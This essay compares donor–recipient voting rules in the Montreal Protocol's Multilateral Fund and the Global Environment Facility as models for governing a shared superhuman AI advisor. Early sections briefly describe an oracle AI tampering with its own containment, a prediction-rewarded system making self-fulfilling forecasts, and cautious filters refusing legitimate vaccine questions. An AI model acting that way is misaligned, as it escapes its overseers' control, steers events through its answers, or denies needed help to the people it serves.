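# Equal donor and recipient voting in global funds as a model for governing a shared AI advisor

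## What is a shared AI advisor, and why would states that do not pay want a vote?

An AI advisor is a superhuman artificial intelligence that answers questions and does not act in the world by itself. If it were shared, a consortium of states would pay for it, own it and decide together how to run it. No such consortium exists, but governments have long experience of running other things jointly. Three international funds are of special interest because they give the countries that receive money a formal share of control over it. They are the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer; the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects more broadly; and the Green Climate Fund. All three distribute money rather than answers, so their record can inform the design of an AI advisor only by analogy.

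### A machine that only answers questions

The usual name for such a system is an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gives the standard definition of an oracle as an AI that can act on the world only through its answers. An AI agent, by contrast, is given a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. In a cholera outbreak, an advisor would give the health ministry a plan to follow, amend or reject, while an agent with the same knowledge would order the vaccine, book the trucks and follow up with the suppliers.

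Bostrom later made finer distinctions in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes the chapter as saying that an oracle only answers questions, a "genie" carries out one command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign" pursues long-range objectives on its own. The guide adds that each type can more or less do the work of the others, because whoever has an oracle can ask it for the blueprint of whatever a genie would have built. This matters for governance because limiting a machine to answers restricts its owners much less than it restricts the machine, and the owners may misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended.

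*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed recent design, called "Scientist AI". It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. For safety, developers would train it to explain events and estimate how probable its explanations are, and would give it no goal to pursue in the world.

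Current AI models already answer difficult questions in most fields of knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading companies are turning them into agents. A superhuman system that only answers questions is still a research plan. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone could build one, and asks why so capable a system would not simply act, or tamper with its own containment. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom shared this worry and thought that such a system, which they called an oracle, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. These doubts are serious, but they concern whether anyone could control the advisor. The question of who should control it arises only if someone can, so this section assumes that the advisor works.

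### What outsiders have at stake

An advisor can change the lives of people who never consulted it. One way is through self-fulfilling forecasts, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses as a safety problem. A system rewarded for correct predictions has an incentive to make predictions that come true because somebody reads them. The paper's remedy is to alternate at random between letting people read the answer and rewarding the system for it, so that the system is never rewarded for an answer that could influence events.

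The advisor could tell its members' finance ministries that a non-member country will default on its debts within the year, and the members could cause the default by calling in their loans. The remedy removes the machine's motive, but it doesn't stop people from reading the forecast and acting on it. The country therefore has a strong interest in whether anyone may ask the advisor for such a forecast.

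Three decisions about an advisor would matter most to a state outside the consortium, and one is who may use it. Computing power is limited, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* points out that any real system reflects some choice about which users to serve. If a member's drug companies and a non-member's ministry of agriculture both want a month of the advisor's time, somebody has to decide who goes first.

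Another decision is which questions the advisor refuses. Nearly everyone wants it to refuse a request for a new pathogen. But a question about vaccine design can resemble a question about pathogens, and a cautious filter will refuse both, even when the vaccine question comes from a country with an epidemic and no other laboratory to turn to. Bengio and colleagues suggest a guardrail that withholds any prediction whose release would influence the world in ways that go against "ethical guidelines", and they give elections as an example. A state without a vote would have to accept guidelines written by others.

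An outsider would also want a say in who sees the questions and answers. A central bank that asks how long it could defend its currency reveals to anyone reading the log that it is worried. Over a year, a log of such questions would be a better source of intelligence than most embassies. The outsider may also want to know what the advisor has been telling its rivals, but the privacy rules that protect its own exchanges would also hide theirs.

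If the owners offer access on decent terms but keep the decisions for themselves, as the seller of any service does, they could rewrite the terms next year, after an outside state has let its own expertise run down. A vote with real influence would protect against that. How much protection a state needs depends on whether it could take its questions elsewhere, which it could do if there were five competing advisors but not if there were only one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), one of several published plans for multinational projects, says that countries shut out of control over AGI (AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people) at worst risk "total disempowerment".

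### Ways of counting votes

The contributors reply that they carry the cost, and they want influence over decisions to depend on who pays. International organizations have argued over this for eighty years, and a hypothetical consortium of twenty states will help illustrate their answers. Five of the states pay for everything, in shares of 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 percent, and the other fifteen pay nothing.

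The simplest rule is one state, one vote. Article 18 of the UN Charter (*Chapter IV*) gives every member of the General Assembly one vote and requires a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting" on important questions. Members who abstain or stay away are not counted, so if 100 of the 193 members vote yes, 50 vote no and 43 do neither, the motion passes with the support of just over half the membership. In the imaginary consortium, one state, one vote would give control to the fifteen states that pay nothing.

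Large states have never liked equal voting. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, reports that the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo told the San Francisco conference, which drew up the UN Charter, that equal voting made one citizen of Iceland worth 1,120 Americans. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), founded at about the same time, weighted their votes instead. In the World Bank's main lending arm, about 5 percent of the votes are "basic votes" divided equally among countries, and the rest follow each country's share of the capital. The United States held 16.05 percent of that arm's votes on 1 April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page. Weighting votes purely by money would leave the fifteen non-contributing states in the example with no votes.

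A third method avoids counting votes. Under the consensus rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a decision passes if no member present formally objects. Payton reports that roughly three-quarters of General Assembly resolutions also pass without a vote. The voting rule still affects these decisions, because delegates bargain in what Payton calls "the shadow of the vote". They know who would win a count, and they concede or hold out accordingly. Payton argues that the states that press for consensus are those that expect to lose a formal vote. Delegates may also disagree about whether consensus has failed. The UN's Law of the Sea conference could vote on the text only after a two-thirds vote had established that its efforts at agreement were exhausted.

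Finally, a rule can combine two counts by requiring a decision to pass two separate tests, which is called a *double majority*. The best-known example is the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states adopt most EU laws. According to the Council's *Qualified majority* page, a decision needs the support of 55 percent of the states (15 of 27), and those states must represent 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention there has the same effect as a no vote, unlike in the General Assembly. The Global Environment Facility, a fund, also uses a double majority, but counts money in place of people.

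The power to block a decision matters as much as the power to pass one. A *blocking minority* is the smallest set of votes that can stop a decision. In the Council, a coalition that relies on the population test needs more than 35 percent of the EU's people and at least four states, so three large countries cannot block a law by themselves. At the World Bank, one country can block some decisions alone. Amendments to the lending arm's charter need 85 percent of the votes, and the members other than the United States together hold only 83.95 percent.

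A *parity board* is a governing board on which two groups of states, usually developed and developing, hold equal numbers of seats. If the imaginary consortium had a board of ten, its five contributors would fill five seats and the fifteen other states would share the remaining five. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank's insurer of foreign investments, adds "parity votes" until developed and developing countries have equal vote totals, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models.

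If fifteen states are divided equally among five seats, three states share each seat. A group of states that shares one board member is called a *constituency*. The IMF's executive board has 25 directors; some represent a single country and the rest represent groups.

A *replenishment* is the periodic negotiation in which contributors pledge new funds. A board might spend four billion dollars over four years under an equal voting rule, while the contributors separately decide among themselves whether to provide five billion or two billion for the next four years.

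Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the major voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this mostly to the difficulty of the design problem and only a little to the great powers. If a rule requires more yes votes, fewer states face decisions they oppose, but agreement takes longer and fails more often. A lower threshold makes it easier for the body to act, but harms the states that keep losing votes.

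### Three things people mean by "voice"

When a government says that a rule gives poorer countries a voice, it may mean that they have a seat, that they can block decisions, or that they can get proposals adopted. A rule that provides one of these may not provide the others.

A seat lets a state see the papers, speak and vote. It has some value because a government in the room learns early what the others are planning, but a shared seat has less. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, note that low-income and lower-middle-income countries at the IMF and World Bank typically belong to constituencies represented by a high-income country or by the group's most powerful member. They also calculate that these countries hold a larger share of the votes than of world output. A country can therefore have many votes for the size of its economy and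 still have another country speak for it.

The table compares blocking and adopting numerically under five rules for the imaginary consortium. Unless stated otherwise, everyone votes and the five contributors vote the same way.

| Rule | Fewest non-contributing states that can block | What the fifteen need to get a proposal adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; 11 of 20 to pass | 10 | Nothing beyond their own votes |
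| Votes by contribution; over half to pass | They cannot block | Contributors with over half the money; their own votes add nothing |
| Consensus | 1 | No objection from any contributor |
| Double majority: 11 of 20 states and over half the money | 10 | At least two contributors, who together provide over half the money |
| Parity board of ten seats; 6 votes to pass | All five of their seats | One contributor's seat |

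People tend to describe the last three rules as a fair balance. Under all three, each side can block the other and neither can win alone, but blocking is harder under some than others. Under consensus, a single state can block a decision. On the parity board, the fifteen non-contributing states must keep all five of their seats together, because a contributor that wins over one of them, perhaps by promising extra access to the advisor, has a majority. The non-contributing states also need only one defector from the other side to pass something they want.

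The value of a block depends on the *default outcome*, meaning what happens if the board reaches no decision. If the advisor stays switched off until the board approves its rules of use, a group that can block approval has a great deal of bargaining power, because the contributors have paid for a machine they cannot use. But if the advisor runs under its existing rules until the board changes them, and those rules bar it from answering the vaccine question, the non-contributing states can block every proposal and still not get their answer. To get it, they have to change the rule, and under four of the five voting systems in the table that requires the consent of at least one state that pays.

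## How does the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund share control equally?

As part of a bargain with developing countries, governments created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay them for the extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. An Executive Committee of fourteen states manages the money, and half of them come from the group that receives it. The committee is therefore a parity board, but its voting rule is stricter than that of the imaginary consortium's board of ten. Seven contributors voting together would need four recipient votes to win, while contributors on the consortium's board would need only one.

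### Fourteen seats

The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* gives seven seats to "Article 5" countries and seven to all other parties to the treaty (the secretariat is the treaty's administrative office). Article 5 countries are developing countries, named after the article of the treaty that gave them extra time to comply. Each group chooses its own members, so the donors cannot choose recipients they find easy to deal with. The Meeting of the Parties, the annual assembly of the treaty's 198 members, then endorses both lists.

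Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each have two Article 5 seats. The seventh seat rotates among those regions and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The non-Article 5 group has no regional seats. Members serve for one calendar year. The chair alternates between the two groups each year, and the group without the chair picks the vice-chair.

The lists for the last two years come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/19* (2024) and its *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025).

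| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 seats | Argentina, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho, Togo | Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho, Mexico |
| Other seats | Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden, United States | Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan, United States |
| Chair | Italy | Lesotho |
| Vice-chair | Lesotho | Australia |

The two halves are roughly donors and recipients, but countries are divided by an old classification rather than by who pays. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by a network of governments that fund international bodies, gives the definition of an Article 5 country, the recipient group. It is a developing country whose annual use of CFCs and halons, two families of ozone-destroying chemicals, was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty took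 effect or at any time from then until 1 January 1999. Kuwait, a rich oil exporter, is therefore grouped with the recipients, as is Kyrgyzstan, while Kyrgyzstan's neighbour Kazakhstan, which is poorer than Kuwait, is grouped with the donors. The terms of reference do not make votes depend on payment either, so a non-Article 5 country that had skipped its contributions would have the same vote as the United States.

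The fund divides control equally between two groups of countries, not among individual countries. The nearly 150 countries eligible for its support share seven seats, about one for every 21 countries. The other fifty or so countries also share seven seats, about one for every seven countries.

One-year terms also produce limited rotation, because a group may send the same country back every year. The United States, Japan and Belgium are on the member lists for 2013 (*Decision XXIV/22*, Ozone Secretariat, 2012), 2022 (InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, 2021), 2024, 2025 and 2026. No Article 5 country is on all five lists, though India and Cuba are each on four. A delegate from Togo or Lesotho will often negotiate with a government that has sat on the committee for a decade or more.

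### Ten votes, with four from each group

Members must first try to reach consensus. If "all efforts at consensus have been exhausted", they may vote. A proposal then passes only if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it, including a majority within each group. When all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs ten yes votes, with at least four from each group.

| Yes votes, Article 5 group | Yes votes, other group | Total | Result |
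|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails: no majority in the other group |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails: short of two-thirds |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Fails: short of two-thirds |

Each test blocks decisions that the other would allow. Under the two-thirds test alone, the seven Article 5 members could decide how to spend the money with the support of only three other members. If the only requirement were a majority in each group, a proposal could pass by eight votes to six, despite opposition from almost half the committee.

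Four no votes from one group will therefore block any proposal, because they leave only three yes votes in that group. Any five no votes will also block it, because they leave only nine yes votes in total. Four no votes split between the groups are not enough. If three donors and one recipient vote against a proposal, it still has ten yes votes, including four from donors, and it passes.

The Ozone Secretariat says on its page about the *Executive Committee* that the voting rule ensures neither donors nor recipients dominate the fund. This is true of adopting proposals but less true of blocking them, since any four members of one group can keep an existing policy in place even if the other ten want to change it.

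Fewer noes can block a proposal when members stay away or abstain, because both tests (on the natural reading of the clause) count only those present and voting. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) names only six non-Article 5 members for the committee's meeting of December 2024, and gives no reason. If the seventh seat was empty, three donor noes would have blocked a proposal, because a majority of six is still four. Likewise, if three of the seven donors abstain, two noes among the remaining four are enough to deny the proposal a donor majority. A donor that dislikes a proposal but does not want to be seen opposing it can therefore help defeat it by abstaining.

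Neither group can loosen the rule through the committee alone. The committee may write other rules of procedure, but they must be consistent with the terms of reference, and the Meeting of the Parties must endorse them.

### Has the committee ever voted?

By June 2026 the committee had held 98 meetings, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Past Executive Committee Meetings*, and it has probably never voted at any of them. *The Multilateral Fund*, a slide presentation about the fund, says that members have equal voting rights and that "decisions have always been taken by consensus", but it is undated, so it can't confirm this for recent meetings. The Ozone Secretariat's page on the committee could mislead a newcomer because it describes the two-thirds vote as the way the committee reaches decisions and doesn't mention consensus.

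The treaty's wider membership offers some indirect support for the slides. In 2026 two candidates from the Eastern European states were competing for one place on the Implementation Committee, a separate body that reviews countries' compliance. In July the treaty's Executive Secretary, Megumi Seki, told delegates that she hoped to avoid a vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the week, *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), paraphrases her as saying that such a vote would be the first under the Montreal Protocol. The governments settled the matter between themselves and approved the members by acclamation. Seki was speaking of the full membership rather than the Executive Committee, but it would be odd for the committee to have voted regularly when the wider membership tried to avoid a single contested election.

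A rule that nobody uses can still affect what people agree to, as Payton argued about bargaining in the shadow of the vote. Under pure consensus, a single donor that objected to a project could hold out indefinitely. On the Executive Committee, the other thirteen members could in principle outvote it, so it has a reason to settle. Four donors objecting together have no such reason, because no vote could defeat them. The same is true of four recipients, which is how the rule protects countries that pay nothing.

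It is harder to say how much a lone objector fears a vote. Unlike the rules of the Law of the Sea conference, the terms of reference do not specify who decides that efforts at consensus are exhausted. After thirty-five years without a vote, anyone who proposed one would also be breaking with custom as well as overruling a colleague. My guess is that the threat is real but weak, though the record supports no more than a guess. In practice, one or two determined states can probably delay a decision for a long time.

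The committee's original rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, require the fund's secretariat to agree each provisional agenda with both the chair and the vice-chair, so each group helps shape it. Any item the members do not finish goes onto the next agenda automatically unless they decide otherwise. This makes a proposal easier to delay than to defeat, and one that fails to win agreement in June will usually return in December.

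### What the committee decides

The committee has real power over the spending. It writes the fund's operational policies and the criteria projects must meet. It draws up the budget and divides the money among three UN bodies and the World Bank, which carry out the work. It approves each country's programme and every project with an agreed incremental cost above $500,000.

"Incremental cost" means the extra expense of getting rid of the chemical. If a refrigerator factory replaces its coolant and installs a faster production line at the same time, the fund will pay for the coolant but not the faster line. The fourteen members decide together which expenses count as incremental, and their decision can be worth a good deal of money to the factory.

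If a recipient country disagrees with a decision on one of its projects below the $500,000 limit, the committee reviews the disagreement, and recipient countries hold half the committee's seats. The committee also nominates the Chief Officer, who runs the fund's secretariat in Montreal and reports to the committee. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes the appointment.

Contributors cannot easily avoid this shared control by spending the money themselves. They may use up to 20 percent of their contributions for projects arranged directly with a developing country, but MOPAN found that these projects go through the same approval, monitoring and reporting as the rest. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026), members at the June 2026 meeting approved activities in 93 countries, plus one regional and one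 global programme, worth about $111 million in all.

The committee does not make some other important decisions. The treaty and its amendments determine which chemicals countries must give up and by when. The Meeting of the Parties can assign the committee new functions. Most importantly, it also sets the size of the fund every three years. In November 2026 it agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, although the treaty's technical panel had estimated that between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion was needed. The seven Article 5 members have an equal vote on how to divide the money, but they cannot use it to increase the total.

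### Eight years over a price list

The committee's longest recent argument was about hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted to replace chemicals that destroy ozone. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut their use. The committee then had to decide how much the fund would pay factories and repair workshops in developing countries per kilogram of HFC avoided. Countries with many air-conditioner factories will naturally want a higher rate than countries that contribute to the fund.

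The Meeting of the Parties asked the committee in 2016 to produce these cost guidelines within two years. The committee began discussing them in 2017. UNEP's report lists the decisions that followed in order.

In 2023 the members agreed on funding terms for the repair and maintenance of cooling equipment. Countries that used little HFC would receive fixed sums for achieving the first required cut of 10 percent. The sums ranged from $135,000 for a country using less than 15 tonnes a year to $360,000 for one using 300 to 360 tonnes. In return, each country had to commit to reaching at least that target without requesting more money. Countries with higher use could receive up to $5.10 per kilogram, and the committee would consider the very largest users case by case. It put off deciding the terms for later stages until 2028.

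The committee did not settle funding terms for manufacturing until December 2024, when it set ceilings that included $13.76 per kilogram for makers of household refrigerators and $9.00 for makers of polyurethane foam. Small firms could get 32 percent above the ceiling in refrigeration and air conditioning and 40 percent above it in foam. Factories that had already converted from an older chemical to HFCs could claim again for converting away from HFCs. But the committee would not fund the conversion of production capacity added after a cut-off date (1 January 2020 for some countries, 1 January 2024 for others), which stops anyone from building a plant in order to be paid for converting it.

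The members still had to settle the "starting point", the total amount of a country's HFC use that the fund would ever pay to remove. They agreed on a formula at their 96th meeting, in May 2025, but left open how to count reductions in servicing for the larger users. They will revisit the level of the starting point at their last meeting of 2029. In *Presentation of the work of the Executive Committee*, given to the Meeting of the Parties in November 2025, the committee's Italian chair, Alessandro Giuliano Peru (2025), nonetheless listed the negotiation on funding levels as concluded.

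The task had a two-year deadline but took about eight years, and parts of it are unfinished. Ten members, including at least four from each group, could have ended the argument by a vote at any point, but there is no sign that anyone tried. UNEP's report records what the members agreed but not who resisted what, so it doesn't show which side conceded more. Both sides gained something, however. Small firms and twice-converted factories did well, and the contributors got ceilings, cut-off dates and promises not to ask for more.

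Some spending continued during the delay. The partial agreement of 2023 let countries plan their first cuts, and by November 2026 the fund had approved at least 91 first-stage national plans, according to a senior UNEP official in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). If members had refused to adopt any guidelines until they agreed on all of them, the side that needed the money sooner would have faced much more pressure to accept whatever the other side offered.

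The argument resumed in July 2026 in a working group of the whole treaty membership. Cuba asked the group to instruct the Executive Committee that its 2028 review of the guidelines should take account of the technical panel's findings on countries that use very little HFC, which face the same fixed costs as bigger users. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho supported Cuba. The European Union, Canada and the United States replied that the panel's report was no basis for instructions to the committee. Canada and the United States added that delegates were already discussing these countries' needs elsewhere in the funding negotiations. The co-chair found no consensus. On the last day, Cuba was not available to report on its informal talks, and the meeting closed the item without action.

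The full membership also works by consensus, so Article 5 countries could not use their majority of about three to one to pass such an instruction, as they easily could have under one state, one vote. Cuba will have to pursue the point in the committee, where it has held a seat since at least 2024 and where the Article 5 members need four of the other seven members to agree.

### MOPAN's assessment

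The fullest outside review of the fund is by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN) and covers 2017 to mid-2019. MOPAN then had 19 member countries, which use its reports to check on the organisations they fund, and Canada led this review. The reviewers read 64 documents and held 27 interviews with staff of the secretariat and the agencies. They also sent a survey to 87 people and received 36 replies, about 40 percent of them from Article 5 countries. The committee's members could contribute only through the survey. For these reasons, the review is better evidence on whether the fund runs well than on whether recipients feel they share control of it.

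MOPAN thought the Fund ran very well. Its structure had stayed broadly the same for almost thirty years, and the reviewers called it effective and enduring. They credited the members with negotiating an elaborate set of rules between countries "with very different priorities". They also noted that turnover was low, and that secretariat staff, committee members and agency officials had known each other for years and trusted each other. That familiarity and trust may explain the absence of votes as much as the terms of reference do.

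MOPAN described decision-making as centralised but clear and transparent. The committee planned the year's finances, combined the agencies' proposals into a three-year business plan, and then approved individual projects. Recipient countries designed their own strategies. They could make minor changes and report them afterwards, but had to ask the committee before making major ones. MOPAN found only limited evidence on whether countries and agencies had enough freedom.

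The criticisms were mostly about learning and openness. MOPAN judged the fund's evaluations too gentle because they reported findings without explaining them, and it found that people remembered lessons without recording them. The fund published its documents, but outsiders could hardly use them because its policies were scattered through the technical papers for committee meetings, with more than sixty papers per meeting. MOPAN treated this as a public information problem. It is presumably also a problem for a small government that joins the committee for a single year and has to vote, or at least consent, based on those papers.

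In its account of 2025, the Multilateral Fund still listed a system for following up on evaluators' recommendations as a subject for future discussion.

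## How does the Global Environment Facility's double weighted majority work?

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects in developing countries on biodiversity, climate change, chemicals and other environmental problems that cross borders. The World Bank ran it as a pilot programme from 1991 until governments restructured it in 1994. A formal vote in the GEF would count both countries and money, whereas one in the Multilateral Fund would count the members of a fourteen-seat committee. A GEF proposal needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries, and those supporters must have made 60 percent of all contributions since the fund began.

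### Thirty-two seats for 186 countries

All 186 participating countries meet in an Assembly every three to four years, according to the GEF's *Organization* page. Between those meetings a Council of 32 members governs the fund. Sixteen come from developing countries, fourteen from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Africa has six of the developing countries' seats, Asia and the Pacific six, and Latin America and the Caribbean four, according to *Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009), an evaluation that included interviews with 31 of the 32 members.

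Developing countries have exactly half of the Council's 32 seats, but the seats themselves carry no votes. In a formal vote, each Council member casts the votes of the countries in their constituency. In 2009, ten constituencies consisted of a single country, usually a large donor. China and Iran were the only developing countries with their own seats, while the Caribbean constituency had 16 countries and the Pacific one had 14. If those numbers still hold, the members for the Caribbean and the Pacific make up 6 percent of the Council in a discussion but would cast 16 percent of the votes counted by country in a formal vote.

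Pérez del Castillo found that 87 percent of the recipient countries without a seat were dissatisfied with how their constituencies worked. They complained of rare meetings, poor information and representatives who ignored their needs. In many constituencies the country with the most votes kept the seat permanently.

The current rules make that hard to change. Under the Council's rules of procedure (GEF, 2024), each constituency chooses its member by the same principles that the Council uses, unless its countries agree otherwise. One of those principles is that a decision needs the support of countries that made 60 percent of the contributions. A country that has made nearly all of its constituency's contributions can therefore block every candidate except its own, and the sitting member stays in office until the constituency agrees.

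Two people chair the Council. The fund's chief executive leads the discussion of which projects to approve and how to use the money, and an elected co-chair leads on appointments, evaluation and the administrative budget. The elected post alternates each year between recipient and non-recipient members. For this purpose, the two members from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union count as non-recipients, so each group has sixteen members. The elected co-chair may not vote, so the alternate member from the same constituency casts its votes that year.

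### From consensus to a formal vote

The voting rule was paragraph 25 of GEF's charter, the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*. It became paragraph 26 when GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) inserted a new paragraph about the evaluation office. Its wording did not change, and the 2024 rules of procedure repeat it.

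The Council must first seek consensus. If it and its chair have made "all practicable efforts" to agree on a matter of substance and consensus still looks unattainable, any member may require a formal vote. This is clearer than the Multilateral Fund's rule, which doesn't specify who may call for one. A member who represents a single small country has the same right to require a vote as one who represents a major donor, although other members may dispute whether all practicable efforts have been made.

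After a member asks for a vote, the secretariat distributes the motion in writing, and the Council may vote on it only at its next meeting. Regular meetings normally take place in June and December, so a dispute that breaks out in June would reach a vote about six months later. The chief executive and the co-chair could shorten the delay by calling a special meeting. Otherwise, both sides have that time to bargain and work out who would win.

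During a vote, the chair calls on the members one by one, and each states how every country in their constituency votes. Members must vote on amendments before the original motion, starting with the amendment that differs most from it. The published meeting summary records each country's vote, so anyone can see if a country voted differently from others in its constituency.

A Council member who represents several countries may cast their votes separately. Switzerland, a donor, shares a constituency with recipient countries from central Asia, and the member for that constituency could vote yes for Switzerland and no for the others. At the World Bank, a director must cast all of a constituency's votes together, so a minority within the group has no effect on the count. The GEF's method lets the minority's votes count, provided the Council member reports its wishes faithfully.

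### Counting countries

Sixty percent of 186 is 111.6, so at least 112 countries must vote yes. Seventy-five countries can block a proposal, because without them only 111 are left.

Both tests require a percentage of the total, not of those present and voting, so a country that abstains, stays away or has nobody to cast its vote has the same effect as one that votes no. Unlike in the Multilateral Fund, an abstention can only help the side that wants to block a decision.

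Any member state of the United Nations can join the fund by depositing a form, without paying anything, and most members are not current contributors. According to GEF (2026), a report by the World Bank as the fund's trustee, 29 countries had formally committed money to the latest four-year round, GEF-8, leaving 157 members that had not. Climate Funds Update's *Global Environment Facility (GEF)* lists 31 contributors rather than 29, including Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa. The GEF's donors and recipients therefore overlap, and a developing country that pays counts towards both tests.

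The table shows how the two tests work together if the 29 have supplied all the money so far. This is a simplification, because some of the 157 may have paid into earlier rounds.

| Who votes yes | Countries | Share of contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 157 non-contributors | 157 | 0 percent | Fails on money |
| All 29 contributors | 29 | 100 percent | Fails on countries |
| All contributors and 82 others | 111 | 100 percent | Fails by one country |
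| All contributors and 83 others | 112 | 100 percent | Passes |
| All non-contributors, and contributors with 55 percent of the money | More than 157 | 55 percent | Fails on money |
| All non-contributors, and contributors with 60 percent of the money | More than 157 | 60 percent | Passes |

To win a vote in the GEF, the contributors have to persuade more than half of the countries that pay nothing. On the imaginary consortium's parity board of ten, they needed only one vote from the other side. It would be much harder to get a majority in the GEF by doing favours for a few governments.

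### Counting money

Any group of donors that has made more than 40 percent of the contributions can block a proposal. By September 2025, donors had pledged about $24.9 billion since the fund began, according to GEF (2025), an earlier trustee report, so 40 percent is a little under $10 billion. This figure is approximate because the trustee's total leaves out some co-financing from the pilot years, which also counts for votes. The charter refers to "actual" contributions, which suggests that donors get no votes for a pledge until they pay it. In September 2025, donors were about $240 million in arrears, and some of that debt dated from the first round in the 1990s.

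It is harder to say which donors could block today, because the trustee's financial summary gives a combined total and not each country's share. The trustee's account of GEF-8 does allow an upper estimate of how many donors it would take. By 7 November 2022, thirteen donors with 23 percent of that round's contributions had made formal commitments. By 16 December, 21 donors with about 66 percent had done so, which means the eight that committed in between must have supplied about 43 percent. If shares over the fund's whole life are similar, eight donors are enough to block.

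The smallest number of donors that can block a decision is probably three. The United States, Japan and Germany, historically the largest contributors, very likely provide more than the required 40 percent of contributions between them, though this is an estimate, not an official count. No single donor is likely to provide close to 40 percent, so the GEF has no equivalent of the veto that the United States holds over changes to the World Bank's charter.

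Counting every payment since 1991 favours countries that paid early. If a new donor had joined in GEF-8 and given $500 million, it would have provided almost 11 percent of the round's new pledges but held only about 2 percent of the votes by contribution, because those votes also reflect three decades of other countries' payments. China or a Gulf state would have to pay generously for many years to match the founding donors' influence.

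The same method protects donors that stop paying. Suppose a country has made 15 percent of all contributions and gives nothing while the others add $10 billion, which would take about eight years at the current rate. Its share would fall only to about 11 percent. Inflation weakens this protection because the voting rule counts a dollar from 1994 the same as a dollar from 2026, although the 1994 dollar bought much more. Even so, a government's present influence depends largely on what earlier governments paid.

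### Blocking, passing and delaying

States that pay nothing can veto a decision under this rule, but only if they act together. They need 75 votes to block it, which is almost half of the 157 non-contributors, spread across several continents and many Council seats. By contrast, three donors' finance ministries could probably agree quickly to block a decision.

Blocking also hurts recipients more than donors. The Council has to approve each work program, the list of projects to be funded, so a deadlock stops new projects from starting. If a donor blocks a work program, the money stays in the fund, while seventy-five recipients that blocked one would delay grants to themselves and their neighbours. The veto is more useful to recipients against a new condition on funding, because the old conditions stay in place if the Council fails to agree.

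Non-contributing states can pass a proposal only with the support of donors who have supplied at least 60 percent of the money, so a few small donors are not enough. If the United States, Japan and Germany together hold more than 40 percent, no proposal can pass a vote without support from at least one of them.

Some of the GEF's other procedures don't depend on the number of countries or their money. If four Council members believe that a project breaks the fund's rules, they can have it sent back to the full Council. The chief executive may then endorse it only if the Council finds that it complies, which would take a consensus or a double weighted majority. Four objectors can therefore hold up a project that was about to go ahead until it gets fresh approval. Members for four groups of small islands or African states could do this as easily as four large donors.

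The Council can also take urgent decisions by mail. The chief executive sends out a proposal and gives members at least two weeks to reply. If any member objects, the proposal moves to the next meeting. Otherwise it passes, although a decision with financial implications also needs replies from two-thirds of the members. Not responding can therefore help a proposal pass by mail, even though it counts against a proposal in a formal vote. Some members told Pérez del Castillo in 2009 that the secretariat was settling too many important matters by mail, without proper discussion.

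Neither donors nor recipients can change the voting rule by a formal vote. The Council must first recommend an amendment to the charter, the Assembly must approve it by consensus, and the trustee and the three original UN and World Bank agencies must then adopt it. In principle, any one of the 186 countries could stop donors from raising the money threshold or recipients from abolishing it.

### Consensus in practice

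The Council has probably never held a formal vote. Jakobeit's *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (2004) reported none since 1994, and Pérez del Castillo reported the same in 2009. The evidence since then is less direct. The GEF's website still describes the Council as deciding by consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025) describes members approving the work program after raising concerns, including whether one country was eligible for aid, and does not mention a vote.

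The definition of consensus is less certain. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* page defines it as a decision to which no member objects. But Pérez del Castillo observed that consensus depended on the judgement of the two chairs, who might look for unanimity, broad agreement or even a simple majority.

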